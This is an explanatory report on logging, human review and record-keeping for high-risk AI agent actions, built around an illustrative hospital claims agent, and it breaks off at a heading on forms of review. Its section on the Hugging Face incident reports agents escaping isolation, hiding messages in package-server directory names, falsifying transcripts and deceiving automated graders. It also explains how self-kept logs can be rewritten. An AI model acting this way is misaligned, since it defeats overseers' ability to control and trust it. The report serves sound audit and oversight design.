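# Logging, Human Review and Retention for High-Risk AI Agent Actions, and What Can Replace Direct Inspection

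## Agent actions, their records, and what makes an action high-risk

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions through software tools, with limited human direction at each step. A chatbot can draft a refund letter, but a person then decides what to do with it. An agent built on the same language model can look up the account, issue the refund and send the letter. Organisations now use agents to write and deploy code, close IT requests, screen job applicants and run payrolls. Whoever deploys an agent has to decide how much of its activity to record, how much a person should check, how long to keep the records and whether anyone outside may read them. Some of these measures can reasonably cover every action and others can't, so the decisions depend largely on which actions count as high-risk.

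The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) for organisations deploying agents, distinguishes an agent's action-space from its autonomy. Action-space is the range of things the agent's tools and permissions let it do, and autonomy is the degree to which it chooses its own steps. A payroll agent that follows a fixed script may have almost no autonomy but still be able to empty an account. A research agent may plan freely even though it can only read files. Computer-use agents, which operate a browser and a desktop by clicking and typing, have a very wide action-space because they can do whatever a person could do at the same machine.

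### One tool call, from instruction to effect

Suppose a hospital runs a claims agent (all figures here are illustrative). The agent prepares bills for insurers, chases unpaid ones, corrects errors and refunds patients who have overpaid. It makes 100,000 tool calls a day. A tool call is one request by an agent to another program, such as to make a payment, change a file or send a message. About 2,000 of these calls are high-risk actions, meaning their failure could cause serious, hard-to-reverse or far-reaching harm.

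A hospital clerk types an instruction to refund last month's overpayments. The harness, which is the software around the model, sends that text to the language model with the agent's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text that names a tool, such as a refund function, and specifies an account, an amount and a reason. No money has moved yet. The harness checks the request against the agent's permissions, may stop to ask a person, and then forwards it to the bank with a credential that identifies the hospital. The bank checks the credential, makes the transfer and returns a confirmation number. The harness adds this number to the text the model works from, and the model produces its next request.

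Every one of these stages can leave a record. Kainan and Hershman (2026), in *Agentic process evidence*, propose a session log in which the request and its result are separate events with a shared identifier. The pairing earns its keep when something breaks. A request without a matching result could mean a refusal, a crash, or a payment whose confirmation never arrived, and only the bank's own books can settle which. (Both authors work for JFrog, a software vendor, and they describe a design that they do not report in operation.)

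Evidence of an agent's action is divided among the developer, the hospital and the bank. If the hospital rents its model through the developer's servers, the developer receives every prompt and returns every reply, and may keep copies for as long as the contract allows, but it cannot independently confirm that the bank paid. If the hospital runs a downloaded model on its own machines, the developer has no record of the action. The hospital, as the deploying organisation, holds the harness's log, the results of the permission checks, the name of whoever approved the refund and the changed entries in its own database. The bank, as the tool provider, holds the incoming request, the credential, the time and the transfer. The bank's records are the best proof that the action took effect, since nobody at the hospital can edit them, but they show little about why the agent acted. Head Topics' *MAS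 warns against sharing bank login details with AI agents* reports a similar complaint from Chia Der Jiun, managing director of the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. He said that a financial institution receiving an agent's instruction does not know whether the agent has the customer's full authorisation or is keeping to its mandate.

IMDA describes a longer chain, with platform providers and app developers between the model developer and the deployer, and one company often fills several of these roles. It advises organisations that buy an agent to ask the supplier for logs of tool calls and access history. The buyer should ask before signing. If the supplier has none, the buyer should look elsewhere or narrow what the agent may do, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data. An investigator starts from a wrong refund and works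 backwards, and Kainan and Hershman point out that a transcript with no reference to the outcome it affected is only a pile of logs. The hospital can fix this simply by putting the claim number in every record.

### Recording, checking, keeping, inspecting

People use "audit trail" and "oversight" loosely for at least four activities. Logging is the automatic recording of what an agent did, when, with what authority and with what result. In human review, a person checks a particular action before or after it takes effect. Retention is how long the record is kept before deletion. Direct inspection means that an outside party, such as an insurer or a regulator, reads the underlying records or examines the system itself.

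Human review takes far more resources than keeping records. A structured record, with fixed fields for who, what, when, permission and outcome, takes 5 kB, so a day's 100,000 calls fill half a gigabyte. A full record also includes the content handled and the reasoning trace, which is the text the model produced while working towards the action and may not reflect what caused it. Full records take 200 kB each, or 20 gigabytes a day for all calls. Storing either kind would add little to a hospital's IT budget. One human review takes five minutes, so reviewing only the 2,000 high-risk actions would take about 167 hours a day, or some 21 people working eight-hour shifts. Reviewing everything would take more than a thousand people. IMDA accepts that continuous human oversight of all agent workflows becomes impractical at scale, and on these figures a single department already reaches that scale.

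Logging, review, retention and outside access are separate practices, and doing one does not accomplish the others. A hospital can log every call and never read the log. A supervisor can approve refunds all afternoon on a screen that stores nothing about what she saw, so nobody can later show that she reviewed them. If the hospital deletes an excellent log after thirty days, an insurer who queries a claim in month six cannot use it. If it keeps records for ten years but lets no outsider read them, a regulator has to rely on the hospital's own account. Dayos, a Singapore automation company among IMDA's case studies, deliberately sets its levels of logging and review separately. Its agent records its reasoning for every low-risk IT ticket it closes, while a designated reviewer audits only a cross-section, biweekly.

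### Classification by use: the EU AI Act

To use those review hours well, the hospital needs a way to pick out the 2,000. It could look at what the system is for, as the EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, does. The Act creates a legal class of "high-risk AI systems", which is different from a high-risk action. Systems enter the class through Annex I, which covers AI in products that EU product-safety law already regulates, or through Annex III, which lists stand-alone uses in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services.

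Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system from the high-risk category if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. The system must also meet one of four conditions: it performs a narrow procedural task, improves the result of work a person has already completed, detects departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or does preparatory work for an assessment. An Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk.

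This method is attractive because a supplier can tell before the first sale which rules apply, and a regulator can attach testing and documentation duties to a product with a stable use. An agent's use changes more easily than that of most software. The Annex III entry on essential services covers, among other things, systems that public authorities (or others on their behalf) use to judge whether people qualify for public benefits and services, including healthcare, and systems that assess risk and set prices in life and health insurance. An agent that bills an insurer for treatment already given appears to do neither. But if a public hospital asks the same agent whether a patient qualifies for publicly funded treatment, the agent plausibly becomes high-risk, even though its code hasn't changed.

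Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, amends the AI Act and entered into force on 27 July 2026, three days after its publication, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Under the new timetable, the high-risk obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's chapter III apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The law firm COBALT gives the original dates as 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The postponed obligations include Article 12, which requires automatic logging.

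Parts of the AI Act already apply to agents. The Future of Privacy Forum (2026) notes that the Omnibus left the general application date unchanged. The law firm Steptoe stresses that the prohibitions on certain practices and the obligations for general-purpose AI models continue to apply. Transparency duties under Article 50 have applied since 2 August 2026, so the supplier of an agent that chats with patients must design it so that patients know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. An addition to the list of banned practices takes effect on 2 December 2026. None of these AI Act duties requires a hospital to log a refund. Data-protection law covers the patients' data regardless of the AI Act's dates.

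### Classification by action: Singapore's guidance

The alternative is to grade each action the agent takes, and IMDA's framework leans this way. It was launched on 22 January 2026, according to the digital ministry's announcement, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026). IMDA revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. Compliance is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out. IMDA first asks whether a whole use case is suitable for an agent, and then which actions within it need a person's approval. It uses the same few considerations in both steps.

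Severity is the most obvious factor. IMDA contrasts an agent that executes financial transactions with one that summarises internal meetings. It also considers the risk higher when an agent can access personal or confidential data, or can change data as well as read it.

Whether an action is reversible depends on more than whether the system can undo it. A meeting booked for the wrong day can be moved, but an email sent to an outside party cannot be taken back. IMDA adds that a change may be hard to reverse because it triggers obligations downstream, as when an agent enters into a contract or a sale. Restoring the database entry is then easy, but it does not cancel the contract.

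Value is the easiest criterion to automate because it is a number. IMDA lists payments above a predefined amount among its standard triggers for human approval, and suggests that users might set lower limits of their own. Reach outside the organisation matters partly because the hospital can correct its own files but cannot order an insurer to do the same. Outside systems also feed the agent text in which an attacker may have planted instructions (prompt injection). Finally, uncertainty covers actions that look unlike the agent's normal work, such as opening a database beyond its job or, in IMDA's example, choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. IMDA also suggests denying by default any new kind of action that no approval policy covers.

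Dayos, for example, scored every type of IT ticket before its agent went live, based on severity, reversibility, and whether a human could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60% of tickets, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything executes. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include production deployments and permission changes. The third criterion fits oddly with the other two because it measures the reviewer's situation rather than the harm. Applied carelessly, it could excuse the fast, high-volume actions that most need to be restrained. Dayos seems to have applied it conservatively, but the account is the company's own and gives no error rates. Dayos also counts tickets, each of which may contain many tool calls, so its 10% is not comparable with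 the hospital's 2%.

Tencent's coding agent, CodeBuddy, makes finer distinctions. It can read a file without approval, but needs approval to edit files, run shell commands or make network requests. Approval to edit lasts only until the session ends. A developer can pre-approve a command pattern, such as one that fetches documentation from a website, but CodeBuddy can require approval again if a later command matches the pattern but ends with a file write. Grading an action therefore requires looking at the tool's arguments as well as its name.

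Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), uses both methods. It proposed that institutions judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it, according to the consultation release reprinted in Mondo Visione's *Monetary Authority Of Singapore Guidelines For Artificial Intelligence (AI) Risk Management* (2025). The final guidelines came out on 7 October 2026 and take effect in phases from October 2027 to October 2028, according to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*. Credit decisions and insurance underwriting need stringent scrutiny, while basic policies suffice for proofreading emails or summarising internal meetings, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. MAS therefore classifies mostly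 by use, but the assessment also considers how autonomous the system is.

MAS addresses individual agent actions in a separate document, Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime (SAFR), published on 3 July 2026. According to Baker McKenzie (2026), it covers what an agent has authority to do, how an institution assesses a proposed action before it executes, and what records remain for review and remediation. Fintech News Singapore reported that it targets agents that initiate payments, submit trading orders or approve credit applications. The Business Times' *How banks in Singapore put agentic AI to work* describes checkpoints that include whether the agent is registered and which controls the proposed action should pass. SAFR is not regulatory guidance, so a Singapore bank has official expectations about its uses of AI but only a well-developed suggestion for single agent actions. MAS made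 no commitment when asked whether SAFR might become mandatory, Fintech News Singapore reported, and it plans to consult in 2027 on what further guidance agents need.

### Where the two methods fail

Recruitment falls within Annex III's employment field. X0PA, a recruitment-software company in IMDA's case studies, uses agents to score and rank candidates, while people make the shortlist and the final choice. Suppose the same system also books interviews. IMDA uses rescheduling a meeting as an example of an easily reversed action, but under classification by use the booking would be high-risk because it belongs to the same system as the ranking. The exception in Article 6(3) would not change this, because as worded it exempts whole systems and excludes any that profile candidates. How much this over-inclusion matters depends on what the high-risk label requires. Logging harmless bookings takes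 little storage, at 5 kB a call. Requiring a person to approve them takes a good deal of reviewers' time, and IMDA warns that constant approval requests cause alert fatigue, so a reviewer who has approved two hundred bookings is less likely to notice a bad ranking.

Missing a destructive step is worse than reviewing a harmless one. Ordinary internal IT work is not an Annex III use, yet IMDA lists deleting a production codebase among the things a malfunctioning agent can do. Kainan and Hershman recount a real case from July 2026, in which OpenAI models in an internal cybersecurity evaluation circumvented the controls that should have isolated them from the internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A list of sensitive uses would not normally cover a laboratory's internal test. Grading by action could have flagged the first attempt to reach an outside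 network, though it is unclear whether anyone would have acted on it in time.

Grading risk by action also has gaps, most plainly with payment limits. Suppose the hospital requires approval for any refund above $10,000. If the agent sends $48,000 to one account as six payments of $8,000, none of them needs approval. The agent might split the sum simply because an earlier attempt failed at the limit, or because a scanned letter contained a planted instruction to do so. To catch this, the limit has to apply to a running total. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data-privacy company, does something similar for its payroll agent. Before each monthly cycle, the human resources director issues a credential that caps the consolidated bank transfer for the whole cycle, and secure hardware blocks anything above the cap. This works for payroll because someone can estimate the total in advance as base salaries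 plus a margin. Refunds have no such known total, and a cap per payee still misses money that goes to several payees or comes from several agents with separate counters.

Damage can also build up over several calls, none of which looks responsible on its own. IMDA gives the example of a hallucinated stock figure that leads later steps in a supply chain to reorder far too much or too little. In the hospital, the agent might alter one row of the table that translates treatments into billing codes. The edit is internal, involves no money and takes seconds to undo, but the agent could then submit 3,000 claims with the wrong code over the weekend, each for a modest sum. The agent might also read a patient's file and later attach a summary to a routine email. Both actions are part of its job, but together they are a data breach. A similar problem arose when Google and Singapore government agencies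 tested a computer-use agent on applications for social assistance. In a significant number of cases, the agent included personal details that the application did not need, sometimes because it assumed it had to supply everything it had.

A partial remedy is to grade a step by how much depends on it, so that an edit to a shared table counts as all the edits it will cause. Dayos does roughly this when it puts corrections to integration mappings in the tier that needs an engineer's approval. IMDA also recommends taint tracing, which maps workflows to show how untrusted data could travel through them. IMDA's case studies include no figures for how often such chains occur or how many of them these measures stop, so the support for both remedies is based more on reasoning than on measurement.

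### Sorting the hospital's actions

The two methods fail in different places, so the hospital does better using both. It can determine which legal regime covers the agent from the agent's use, and which calls deserve five minutes of a person's time from the action, as long as it counts running totals and knock-on effects as part of the action. The table applies both methods to six of the agent's actions. The dollar limits are illustrative, and the column on use assumes that the hospital is in the EU.

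| Action | What a failure would do | By use (Annex III) | By action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a claim's status on an insurer's website | Cause a delay | Outside | Ordinary |
| Correct a spelling mistake in a draft claim | Lead to a rejected claim that staff can resubmit | Outside | Ordinary |
| Refund a patient | Send out money that may not come back | Outside | High-risk if the payee's monthly total passes $10,000 or the account is new; otherwise ordinary |
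| Change the bank account on file for a patient's refunds | Divert every later refund | Outside | High-risk |
| Edit the shared table of billing codes | Spread one error to thousands of claims | Outside | High-risk |
| Assess whether a patient qualifies for publicly funded treatment | Leave a patient without care | Probably inside, if done by or for a public authority | High-risk |

A rule based only on monetary value would miss the change of bank account and the edit to the code table, since neither moves any money. If the rule were based only on what the system is used for, it would flag just the last row, and it would rate the agent's spelling corrections as equally serious because they come from the same system. An action that isn't in the table, such as a request to install new software, should be treated as high-risk until somebody has looked at it.

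The refund row also shows that the figure of 2,000 depends on where the hospital sets its limit. If the hospital lowered the limit and 500 more refunds a day became high-risk, it would need another 42 hours of review every day. If it raised the limit, it would need fewer reviewers, even though the agent's actions hadn't changed. The manager who pays the reviewers therefore always has an incentive to raise the limit, which is a good reason for someone else to set it.

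## What to log and how to make the log trustworthy

Suppose a patient tells the hospital in October that a $12,000 refund due in August never arrived. The hospital has to find out whether the claims agent made the payment, on whose instruction and to which account. A clerk who had handled the refund could explain what she did, but the agent can't because its session ended in August, and any explanation from a new session of the same model would only be a guess. So the record has to contain all the information the hospital would otherwise have asked the clerk for.

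### The fields and the questions they answer

The hospital's $10,000 limit makes this refund a high-risk action. A useful record of it has an identifier, a time and eight other fields. The entries below are illustrative.

| Field | Question it answers | Entry for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Who asked for this, and in what words? | Clerk 214: "refund last month's overpayments" |
| Permission and its source | Whose authority did the agent use, and who granted it? | Grant R-88 from the finance director, for refunds only |
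| Agent and model version | Which software acted, and under which rules? | Claims agent 3.2, the model that answered, approval policy 7 |
| Tool call and parameters | What exactly did the agent request? | Refund function, $12,000, account 4471, claim 90313 |
| Data touched | What did the agent read or change, and what stood there before? | Patient's bill read; balance changed from $12,000 to $0 |
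| Approver | Who agreed, when, and to which details? | Supervisor 31, at 14:02, for this amount and this account |
| Outcome | What happened? | Bank confirmation 5520817 |
| Link to the previous step | What led to this? | Record 4118, in which the agent read a scanned letter |

The permission field is easy to get wrong because the credential the bank checks identifies the hospital. It is the same for every refund, including one the agent makes because of an instruction hidden in a scanned letter. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a system must also establish whose authority the agent is using, for what task and through which chain of delegation. If the claims agent hands part of the job to a second agent, the record should name both agents and the person they were acting for.

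The version field should cover more than the model. Kainan and Hershman distinguish the model that the harness requested from the one that produced the response, since the two can differ. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) adds tool definitions and the controls around the agent, such as the approval rule. If the hospital raised its refund limit from $10,000 to $15,000 in September, an investigator in October would need to know that the limit was $10,000 when the agent acted.

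For any change to data, the log should record both the old and new values. A record-keeping guide from AESIA (2025), Spain's AI supervision agency, gives the example of an AI system that administers insulin and records the patient's blood glucose before and after each dose. Recording the old value would also let the hospital undo a wrong edit to its billing-code table without first working out what the code used to be.

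The approval has to refer to the same details as the tool call. If the supervisor approved a refund to one account and the agent sent the money to another, a field containing only "approved" would hide the error.

### What the law and the drafts require

Under Article 12 of the EU AI Act, which will apply to high-risk AI systems from December 2027 at the earliest, a high-risk system must technically allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime (European Commission, *Article 12*). The logs must serve three purposes: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting the deployer monitor operation. The article sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification systems, which must record when each use began and ended, the reference database, the input that led to a match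 and the people who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, including an agent like this one, suppliers have to work out the fields from the three purposes, and two competent suppliers could easily arrive at different lists.

AESIA's non-binding guide helps providers work out what to log. It lists 19 attributes that records often contain, including the model's version and configuration, the source of the input data, the output, and any alerts. The list suits a system that takes an input and returns a result, but it has no separate entry for the parameters of a tool call or the person who approved an action. The guide's method is more useful to the hospital. A provider goes through each measure in its risk management plan and decides whether it needs evidence that the measure worked. If the plan has a supervisor approve large refunds, the approval is an event to record.

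*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a log format designed for AI agents. The proposal is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's standards, but it is not itself a standard. Each record has eleven mandatory fields, including the agent's identity and version, the type of action, the outcome and a reference to the preceding record. A refusal has its own outcome code, so an investigator can distinguish a blocked payment from one that failed.

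To protect privacy, Sharif's draft format stores a hash of a tool call's parameters instead of the parameters themselves. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different one. An investigator could use the hash to confirm that the hospital's copy of its refund request was genuine, but if the hospital had lost the copy, the record would not show where the money went. The model's name and the authorisation mechanism are optional, and the field for human involvement covers people who intervene in or override an action. A hospital that adopted this format for high-risk actions would have to make several optional fields compulsory and add one for the approver.

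The draft is also a weak authority. It lists an expiry date of 29 September 2026, and its introduction wrongly says that Article 12(2) requires following recognised standards.

A second IETF draft, on identity management for AI agents, does come from a working group. Zhao reports that its seven minimum audit fields include the action requested but omit the arguments that determine its effect, such as the recipient. The Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP, a software-security organisation, recommends logging those arguments. Without them, the log for the missing refund would show that the agent made a payment, but not that it sent $12,000 to account 4471.

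Formal standards for logging are close but unfinished, so for now the hospital has to write its own list of fields. According to Zhao, ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, had been at the final-draft stage since 28 August 2026, and prEN 18229-1, a European standard that also covers logging, was under approval at the end of September. There is little dispute about the aim. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026), who summarise a scientific meeting held in Singapore in May, name auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. But they find that some of the practices behind these principles are much more mature than others.

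### A hash chain on three records

A complete set of fields is worth little if somebody can quietly change them afterwards. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which each record stores the hash of the one before it. In Sharif's version, the rule is:

stored hash in record *n* = SHA-256(record *n* − 1)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Each hash covers the whole previous record, including the hash stored there, which links all the records together. Real hashes in this format have 64 characters. The four-character hashes below are invented.

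| Record | Content | Stored hash of previous record | Hash of this record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent requests refund of $12,000 to account 4471 | None | a7f3 |
| 2 | Bank confirms the transfer | a7f3 | 9c02 |
| 3 | Agent emails the patient | 9c02 | d415 |

Suppose an employee who has diverted the money changes the account number in record 1. The hash of record 1 becomes 51be, but record 2 still contains a7f3. Anyone who recomputes the chain sees the mismatch. The employee could replace a7f3 with 51be, but that changes the hash of record 2, so it no longer matches the 9c02 in record 3. Hiding an edit to any record therefore requires changing every later record.

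If the employee controls the whole log, however, she can make all the corrections. Record 3 is the last one, so the chain verifies again once she has updated it, and a computer can do all this in a moment. Digital signatures help only if she lacks the signing key. In Sharif's draft, the records are signed with the agent's own key, so whoever runs the agent may be able to sign the false version too.

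The remedy is to give the latest hash to somebody else at regular intervals. If the hospital had sent its latest hash to its insurer every evening as a checkpoint, the insurer would have d415 and could prove that the rewritten chain ends in a different value. Only records written since the last checkpoint could still be rewritten without detection. The hospital should also chain its sessions together. Sharif's format starts a new chain with every session, so someone could delete a whole session without breaking a link.

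None of this reveals an action that the agent never logged. If the agent makes a second refund without recording it, records 1 to 3 still match one another and the checkpoint still matches record 3. More elaborate structures such as Merkle trees reduce the work of checking large logs but also miss unlogged actions. Kainan and Hershman acknowledge that a valid signature on one of their own logs does not show that the log includes every relevant fact.

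Some experimental evidence supports this. Zhao cites a 2026 preprint by Dai and colleagues, *Hearsay*, which tested a hash chain over the log that an agent's harness keeps about itself. The chain flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers inserted, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all of them.

### A record that the agent does not write

Zhao shows that checking an organisation's claims about its agents, such as "a person approves every external email", raises a more basic problem than the choice of cryptography. For records to settle such a claim, it has to specify, before anyone opens a log, the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records needed and who writes each of them, and the rule for deciding. An auditor can then find that the records support the claim, contradict it, or are not enough to decide it.

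No sound decision rule can return "supported" from the agent's log alone, even if the log has signatures, hash chains and checkpoints. The central proof compares two possible histories of August at the hospital. In one, the agent made 40 large refunds, all with approval. In the other, it made the same 40 and one more, which nobody approved and the agent didn't log. The agent's log is identical in both histories, so a rule that uses only this log must give the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be false in the second history, so a sound rule can't return it in either.

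Zhao draws three conditions from this argument. The first is coverage, which means the evidence must rule out an unrecorded violation. In practice, this usually requires someone other than the agent or the team running it to record each action. Second, an independent record must show that a person approved the action and its particular details. A click logged only by the agent's own interface does not meet this condition, because the log could look the same if nobody had clicked. Third, an auditor must test completeness separately from integrity, because a log can be missing entries even if nobody has altered the ones it contains.

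Contradicting a claim is much easier than supporting it. Zhao illustrates this with a hypothetical firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm's policy requires a person to approve the recipient and the attachment beforehand through a separate authorisation server. For one email, the agent's chat window logged a confirmation and the mail gateway logged the delivery, but the server's complete log contained no approval. That single email contradicts the firm's claim to have followed the policy all month. For another email, the server's log had been lost in a storage migration. Zhao treats this case as undecidable and counts the lost log as a separate failing. In the last example, the agent's signed log passed verification but contained only three of the four emails the gateway had delivered.

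The hospital already has most of the second records it needs. For refunds, it should match the bank's statement against the agent's log in both directions. If a refund is in the log but not on the statement, it either failed or never happened. If a transfer is on the statement but not in the log, the agent did not record it. The database can keep its own list of edits to the billing-code table, and the mail gateway can keep a list of emails sent. Software can compare these records with the agent's log every night, so people need to look only at the mismatches.

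The matching works only if the agent has its own accounts. In Zhao's example, nobody could tell who sent the fourth email, because a person could have used the same account. Similarly, if the hospital's clerks and its agent share a bank credential, the bank's statement won't show which of them made a transaction.

Independence is also a matter of degree. The IT department's gateway log is a good check on the agent and the billing team, but a weaker one on the hospital as a whole, because the IT department answers to hospital management. A regulator who suspected the hospital of deceit would rather have the bank's records. Zhao's conditions are necessary but not sufficient, since they don't help if the agent finds a route that no second system covers. Zhao has also not yet tested the method on a deployed agent.

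### The Hugging Face incident

The July 2026 intrusion by OpenAI's models at Hugging Face is a partial test of these ideas. Three organisations reconstructed the events from different records, and each organisation's records had gaps that another's could fill.

Hugging Face worked mainly from a log the agents had left behind. According to the company's account, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), it recovered about 17,600 actions, covering 9 to 13 July, from a code sandbox the agents had used. It then correlated these with its own platform logs, so the victim did the two-sided matching that Zhao recommends, but after the attack.

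Matching the two companies' records also revealed who was responsible, which neither company had been able to establish from its own logs. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, apparently without knowing that OpenAI's agents were behind it. On 20 July OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files it had preserved from an outside storage account, and asked Hugging Face about them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response, and had also come across the same storage account and the name of an OpenAI server.

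Going by the timeline in its technical report, OpenAI could have acted much earlier on the information it had. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The agents had built the board on Artifactory, a server meant to supply them with software packages. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an evaluation and found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator control of the server. OpenAI took it offline, fixed some weaknesses and resumed the evaluations on 7 July.

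The next alert to prompt an investigation came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion had ended, and it concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response had not recognized the significance of the message board, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed the signs and failed to act on them. Almost eight weeks passed between the first sighting and the July alert. More logging would probably not have shortened that delay, because the people who already had the evidence didn't see its importance or couldn't get others to act.

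METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main source on the agents' reasons and how they cooperated. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, sent two staff members to OpenAI for six days in total, with a researcher from Redwood Research. They relied mainly on about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, and on a copy of the message board, which held over 70,000 messages and files. About 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

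OpenAI first provided about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that this set was incomplete, OpenAI supplied a larger one based on a simple search for agents that had accessed the board. To test the new set, METR took 100 random messages from the board and looked in the transcripts for the actions that had produced them. It concluded that the set covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. METR could make this estimate only because the board was a separate record from the transcripts.

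Even then, the records had gaps that a better design would have closed:

- The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action. METR reconstructed these and checked its method against exact times for 20 tool calls that OpenAI retrieved.
- Most transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity, partly because resets of the agents' computing environments had wiped recent history. METR estimated that it had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.
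- OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, by which time agents had gained administrator access to systems running Artifactory. METR thought it unlikely that they had changed or deleted messages but couldn't rule it out. A checkpoint held elsewhere since early July would have settled the question.

The most serious problem was that some transcripts were false in places. A few agents developed a way to make a transcript show one tool call while a different one ran, and shared it with the others. METR found clear evidence of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. All the cases it found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The agents said they were trying to fool the automated scorer they believed would read their transcripts, and METR found no sign that they wanted to mislead people.

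OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see, whereas METR says that agents altered outputs in the transcripts it received. The two statements may concern different sets of logs. The organisations published on the same day, and METR hadn't seen OpenAI's report beforehand, so neither document resolves the discrepancy.

The false entries violate Zhao's assumption that an agent may leave actions out of its log but never records one it did not take. Zhao's proof that an agent's log alone cannot support a claim still stands, since an agent that can also invent entries deserves even less trust. But an auditor can no longer treat an entry as proof that the agent took the action described, even when the entry counts against the agent. For a high-risk action, the second record has to confirm both that the action happened and what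 it was.

### How much content to keep

The hospital could keep structured records, full records or a mix of the two. On the illustrative figures, the daily volumes are:

| What the hospital keeps | Calls per day | Volume per day |
|---|---|---|
| Structured records for all calls | 100,000 | 0.5 GB |
| Full records for high-risk calls | 2,000 | 0.4 GB |
| Full records for all calls | 100,000 | 20 GB |

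The first two rows together come to 0.9 GB a day, or about 330 GB a year, compared with 7.3 terabytes a year for full records of everything. Storage is cheap either way. The main reason to log less is that a full record of every call would copy every patient file the agent has opened, and the hospital would have to protect that copy as carefully as the original. AESIA lists confidentiality among the principles of record management, and Zhao advises keeping only the fields needed for the decision in an independent record.

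However, it is hard to know in advance which calls will matter. OpenAI's agents passed messages in the names of directories on the package server. A classification by action would probably have rated requests to a package server as ordinary, and a structured record with only a hash of the parameters would have hidden the messages. So every structured record should keep the parameters readable, with codes replacing patients' names where possible.

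The explanation for a high-risk action is also often in the ordinary steps before it. If a scanned letter contained a planted instruction, the agent would have read the letter in one call and sent the money in a later one, so a full record of the payment alone would show only a well-formed refund. The hospital can hold the full content of each session until the session ends, then keep the steps that led up to any high-risk action. Keeping ten earlier calls for each of the 2,000 would add 4 GB a day. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR similarly wants investigators to have complete transcripts or environments from which to reconstruct an incident.

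This arrangement still discards the content of sessions in which every step looked harmless. The hospital could keep a random 1% of ordinary calls in full, at about 0.2 GB a day. The sample would be unlikely to catch an isolated bad session but would probably show a mistake the agent makes every day.

It is less clear how much weight to give the reasoning traces in a full record. They were very informative in the Hugging Face case, where METR used them to establish that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined it anyway because they thought it would help the other agents on the board. A list of tool calls would not have shown this. OpenAI also reviewed traces from earlier training and found that its models were highly explicit about trying to deceive the automated graders.

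The agents may have been so explicit because they did not expect the scorer to read their reasoning. METR noticed that they tried to falsify their recorded actions but seemed uninterested in falsifying their reasoning, and it isn't sure why. Later models may be more guarded, or may reason in ways that are harder for people to follow. The agent also writes the trace itself, so the trace cannot show that nothing is missing. The hospital should investigate if a trace mentions a plan to avoid the approval limit, but it should still ask the bank about an unapproved payment even when the trace gives an innocent reason for it.

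Traces are also very long. Many of METR's transcripts ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), and METR had to delegate most of the reading to agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This used about $400,000 of free computing credit from OpenAI. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and made errors that METR sometimes took a while to catch. In one case, an agent in the attack had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make the deception clear. METR could not rule out that the model had misled it on purpose.

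The hospital has far less to read, but its staff still couldn't get through 2,000 full records a day without help. They can use the structured records to find the few sessions worth opening. To trace the missing refund, they can follow the claim number to the payment and the payment to the scanned letter, then confirm with the bank which account received the money.

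## How much human review to require

A good log helps the hospital work out in October what went wrong with a refund in August. If the hospital wants to stop a bad refund, or recover the money while it still can, someone has to review the action sooner. The five common ways to arrange this differ mostly in what happens if nobody does the review.

### Five forms of review

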